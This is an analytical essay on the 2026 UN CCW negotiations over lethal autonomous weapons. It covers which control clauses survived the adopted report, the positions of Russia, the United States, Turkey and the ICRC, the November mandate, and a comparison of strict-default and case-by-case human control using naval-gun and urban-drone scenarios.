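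The group finished late the following night. The chair had proposed to "stop the clock", which lets a meeting run past its last day while officially ending on time. This probably explains why EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) dates the report to 4 September, while Human Rights Watch says the meeting ended in the early hours of 5 September. The text was not yet public when AFP's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) appeared. UNODA has since listed it among the meeting's documents, but the adopted wording of the clauses on duration and human assessment remains unconfirmed.

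Some indirect evidence suggests that both clauses stayed in the text. In December the clause on mission parameters was third in the list, lettered C. The United Nations transcript of the last afternoon's session shows that Turkey's delegate commented on mission parameters when discussing paragraph 36D. Three clauses therefore still came before it, most likely on the chain of command, human assessment, and limits on duration and scale. The clause would have moved from C to D if the chair had split the first measure, which combined the chain of command with human assessment. The week after that session, the chair also told a preparatory meeting that the adopted report specifies how people exercise control and includes "relevant measures". None of this shows what happened to the wording in the final hours.

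| Element | Draft of December 2025 | Adopted report of September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on duration, area, target types and number of engagements | States should use them to keep effects foreseeable | Probably kept; wording unconfirmed |
| Human assessment of legal obligations, including the effects of identification, selection and engagement | States should ensure it | Probably kept; wording unconfirmed |
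| Ethical considerations | States should ensure due regard | Cut, according to Human Rights Watch |
| No significant change to mission parameters without a human | States should ensure it | Probably kept, judging by Turkey's statement |
| Timely deactivation and/or self-destruction, self-deactivation or self-neutralisation | States should ensure it | Unconfirmed |
| Use only against military objects | States should restrict use to them | Missing from the July draft, according to the ICRC; nothing suggests that it returned |
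| Predictability, reliability, traceability and explainability | Absent | In the July draft, but cut from the final text, according to Human Rights Watch |

Human Rights Watch adds that the final version no longer refers to the design and development of the weapons. This matters for time limits because a timer has to be built into the weapon. If the elements cover only use, an army could buy thousands of munitions without timers and promise to keep each mission short. It might well keep that promise while its communication links worked, but it might not if they failed.

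The loss of traceability is also a setback for anyone who wants to check afterwards who decided what. Chile had noticed on 3 September that the draft no longer gave explainability the same status as the other three qualities. By the end all four were gone, which suggests that the draft was losing content quickly.

### Human assessment is not human selection

The December clause on human assessment requires a person to assess legal obligations, "in particular with regard to the effects" of identification, selection and engagement. It is not a stage requirement, because a person can make the whole assessment before the weapon performs any of those functions. If the commander studies the munition's error rates and the pictures of the road at 13:30, then launches at 14:00, she has made the assessment, even though the munition selects the truck.

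In 2025, according to Reaching Critical Will, the chair asked delegates which features of the context should determine how much control is necessary and when people must exercise it. The December draft keeps the word "context" but does not specify those features.

Some delegations wanted stricter requirements. In the last week's debate, covered by another United Nations transcript, Bangladesh's delegate said that humans should determine the specific targets as well as define the category. The delegate therefore supported replacing "a specific group of targets" with "a group of specific targets", as the ICRC and others had suggested, so that a human would have determined every member of the group. Ireland said that the operator's assessment of the target degrades the longer a system operates and the farther it goes, which amounts to the argument for a time limit.

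Both delegates were discussing the characterisation of LAWS. If all their points had been accepted, more weapons would have counted as LAWS, but no one would have been required to choose the target, or to choose it recently.

### What each side wants

The ICRC regards the elements as a sufficient basis for negotiating a treaty, but it wants the treaty itself to go further. It would ban autonomous weapons that target people and restrict all others to targeting objects that are military by nature.

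The ICRC gives several reasons for the ban on targeting people. A weapon might attack soldiers who are wounded, sick or surrendering. Police forces might adopt it, although human rights law permits force only when it is absolutely necessary and as a last resort. Armed groups and criminals might also get hold of it. The first reason shows a limit of time caps. A truck usually takes minutes or hours to change hands, but a soldier can surrender in a second, so a cap short enough to protect him would be too short for any weapon to operate.

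By September, 76 states supported negotiating binding rules, according to Human Rights Watch. Seventy of them are parties to the CCW, more than half of its 128 members. Austria's delegate told the preparatory meeting that states need legal clarity and should avoid a "myriad of national approaches and interpretations".

Russia takes nearly the opposite position. In the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, an automatic transcript of the same meeting, the Russian delegate called human control an important element in complying with IHL and said states should decide its specific forms and methods for themselves. He saw no convincing argument for new restrictions and thought the weapons could reduce the harm done in war. This position lets Russia endorse human control without giving other governments any way to tell whether Russia exercises it.

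ThePrint reported in March 2026 that the United States, like Russia, opposes new binding instruments and argues that existing law suffices. That month the American delegation reportedly suggested the words "good faith human judgement and care", which would put the emphasis on the commander's state of mind. A commander who took care and acted in good faith would meet this standard even if she launched a munition to operate for six hours. To show a violation, an outsider would have to show that she was careless or insincere, which is much harder than checking whether a weapon exceeded a time limit.

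Turkey joined the consensus in September on terms that it read into the record. Its delegate said that references to control and human judgement create no legal standards beyond existing IHL and should not be read as requiring "constant direct human control" at every phase of a weapon's use. Turkey also said that the clause on mission parameters still allows autonomous functions within parameters that a human has authorised beforehand, and that the elements should not become the basis of a binding instrument.

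Neither Turkey nor the ICRC demands constant direct control, but they disagree about what should replace it. The ICRC would set new limits on targets, time, area and supervision, while Turkey would add nothing to the law that states already accept.

Agreement was so limited that the chair removed a paragraph from an earlier draft because delegations disagreed over "shall" and "should". The paragraph opposed making, acquiring or transferring lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS) that could not be used lawfully. The chair explained on 3 September that some delegations rejected "shall" because it sounded like a treaty, while "should" risked weakening duties that states already have. Austria, Brazil, Chile, Cuba, New Zealand and the Philippines voiced regret or concern, but none of them blocked the draft over it.

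### The November mandate

The CCW's members held their Seventh Review Conference in Geneva in November 2026. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed opening negotiations on rules, and UN Secretary-General António Guterres had wanted a binding deal by the end of the year. AP's *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots* (2026) reports that the conference instead agreed to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028, without committing to binding rules.

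Some delegations objected to the word "negotiate", the conference's president, Julien Thöni, told reporters. Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact* reports that "develop" replaced it. A group of governmental experts now has two years to draw up an instrument and recommend its legal nature. The group may recommend a binding protocol, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). CNA's *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* (2026) attributes the weaker outcome to opposition from big arms producers, including the United States, Russia and Israel.

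Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the agreement a significant achievement and said that the way to a binding instrument was "still open". The ICRC regretted a missed opportunity. Both descriptions seem fair. The group's previous mandate was to formulate elements of an instrument, and the new one is to produce the instrument itself. But any member can still block it, and those with the most advanced weapons are the most likely to do so.

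Supporters of a treaty could negotiate one outside the CCW, as states have done before with cluster munitions. The UN General Assembly can act by majority vote. In October, according to the ICRC's statement in Anews, 163 states backed a resolution in one of the Assembly's committees that called for negotiating an instrument. A treaty made outside the CCW could contain a real time limit or stage requirement, but it would probably not bind Russia or the United States, whose armies have the most to limit, at least at first.

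### Fixed rules or case-by-case control

The governments that prefer "appropriate" control reasonably argue that no single rule suits both a ship's gun and a quadcopter. Their opponents reply that if the standard depends on context, then in war the person who wants to attack will usually be the one who decides what it requires.

Daniele Amoroso, a lawyer, and Guglielmo Tamburrini, a philosopher of science, tried to answer both sides in *Toward a Normative Model of Meaningful Human Control over Weapons Systems* (2021). They agree that different weapons need different amounts of control. But they hold that control must do three jobs every time:

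- A person must serve as a fail-safe, who can prevent the weapon from carrying out an indiscriminate attack.
- Somebody must be in a position to bear criminal responsibility if the attack is a crime.
- People, and not machines, must take the decisions that affect the life, bodily integrity and property of those caught up in the war.

Amoroso and Tamburrini also propose that the stricter levels of control apply by default, which means roughly that a person chooses the target, with or without suggestions from the machine. States could allow looser control for particular weapons and uses only by listing them in an international agreement. Amoroso and Tamburrini argue that because nobody can yet predict well how these weapons will behave in a real battle, the burden of proof should lie on whoever wants less control.

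Context still matters under this scheme, but governments weigh it together and in public before a war begins. A commander can't grant herself an exception during a battle.

The philosopher Nathan Gabriel Wood defends some of the weapons that this default would exclude, arguing that a weapon can be permissible even if nobody oversees it when it attacks. A sympathetic version of the case does not assume that machines have good judgement. For example, a weapon might hunt submarines in a remote stretch of ocean during a war. The people who launch it have chosen the waters, the sonar signature and the duration, and they have good reason to expect that anything it hits will be an enemy submarine. A supervisor would see only the same sonar signal, over a link that sea water mostly blocks. Requiring a supervisor would make the weapon much less useful without making the attack much more lawful or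 humane.

Oversight at the moment of attack can also offer almost no protection against mistakes. In 2003, Patriot crews were present and could have held fire, but still shot down friendly jets. If the standard is whether people had good grounds to expect a lawful result, a well-prepared launch can meet it better than an approval given in confusion during the attack.

#### A defensive gun at sea

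Both approaches allow the gun. Wood's side can easily justify this because the crew can make the important judgements in advance when the sea is empty.

Amoroso and Tamburrini would need an agreed exception, and this is about the easiest exception to write. The gun fires at objects, a sailor can stop it, and the officer who switched it to automatic is there to answer for the result. An entry in a treaty annex could allow automatic fire against incoming projectiles, from a crewed ship, in waters the crew has found clear of civilian and friendly traffic, for up to an hour before an officer must decide again. (The hour is invented.)

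The two approaches differ once the ship comes into port. The gun is now among ferries and under an airport's approach path, so shells that miss could hit bystanders. Under case-by-case control, the captain has to notice that her judgement at sea no longer holds. Under the exception, her permission has already lapsed, because the entry covers only clear waters. A tired captain would do better under the exception. But if a missile attacks the ship in port, the default requires someone to approve each shot, and there may not be time. The drafters would have to decide in advance whether to accept that risk, and I doubt they would agree quickly.

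#### A drone over a town

Suppose the commander wants to send a drone into a town to find and destroy military trucks. Under the strict default, a person must pick the truck. If the link fails before anyone has picked one, the drone must not strike. States could list an exception, but it's hard to imagine a defensible one for trucks in a town.

Wood's argument is little help to the commander here, because it permits unsupervised weapons only where people have good grounds to expect a lawful result. On a street where a civilian arrives every minute, those grounds disappear almost as soon as the drone takes off. Careful case-by-case control therefore forbids this attack as firmly as the default does.

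The two approaches give different results in a harder version of the case. The army believes everybody left the town a week ago. Enemy tanks are hiding between the houses and shelling the next village, and jamming covers the whole area, so no pilot can select targets there. The commander wants to send a drone that attacks only tanks, for ten minutes, within six blocks.

Wood's reasoning could well allow this, because tanks are military by nature, few civilian objects resemble them, the window is short, and delay means more deaths in the village. The strict default forbids it unless states have already agreed an exception for such cases. If the town is empty, the default protects nobody and the shelling continues. Supporters of fixed rules shouldn't dismiss that harm.

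But this depends on the belief that the town is empty. Old and sick people often stay behind and shelter in cellars, where a reconnaissance drone won't see them. The commander's information is a week old, she is under pressure, and she has a strong motive to believe the town is empty. If she is wrong, it may take months for anyone to find out. Case-by-case control relies most on her judgement when it is least reliable and hardest for others to check.

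This favours a strict default on land, wherever civilians might be, and exceptions at sea and in the air, where the crew can see most of what matters. An exception for the tank drone is still possible. It could require fresh surveillance of the six blocks, a target that is military by nature, a ten-minute limit and a single strike. Those conditions combine a time cap with the other limits, and they let an investigator check later whether the surveillance took place. An army that couldn't meet them would have to use something else.

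The scheme is politically weak because one government can veto an exception for another's gun if exceptions need consensus. No state that relies on such guns will therefore accept the default until its own weapons are on the list. Every delegation would bring its own list, and the exceptions could become so long that the default covered only weapons no state wanted. But each exception would be in writing, where other governments could object to it. At present, Russia decides for itself what counts as control and the Pentagon decides for itself what is appropriate, so other governments have no agreed text to hold either of them to.
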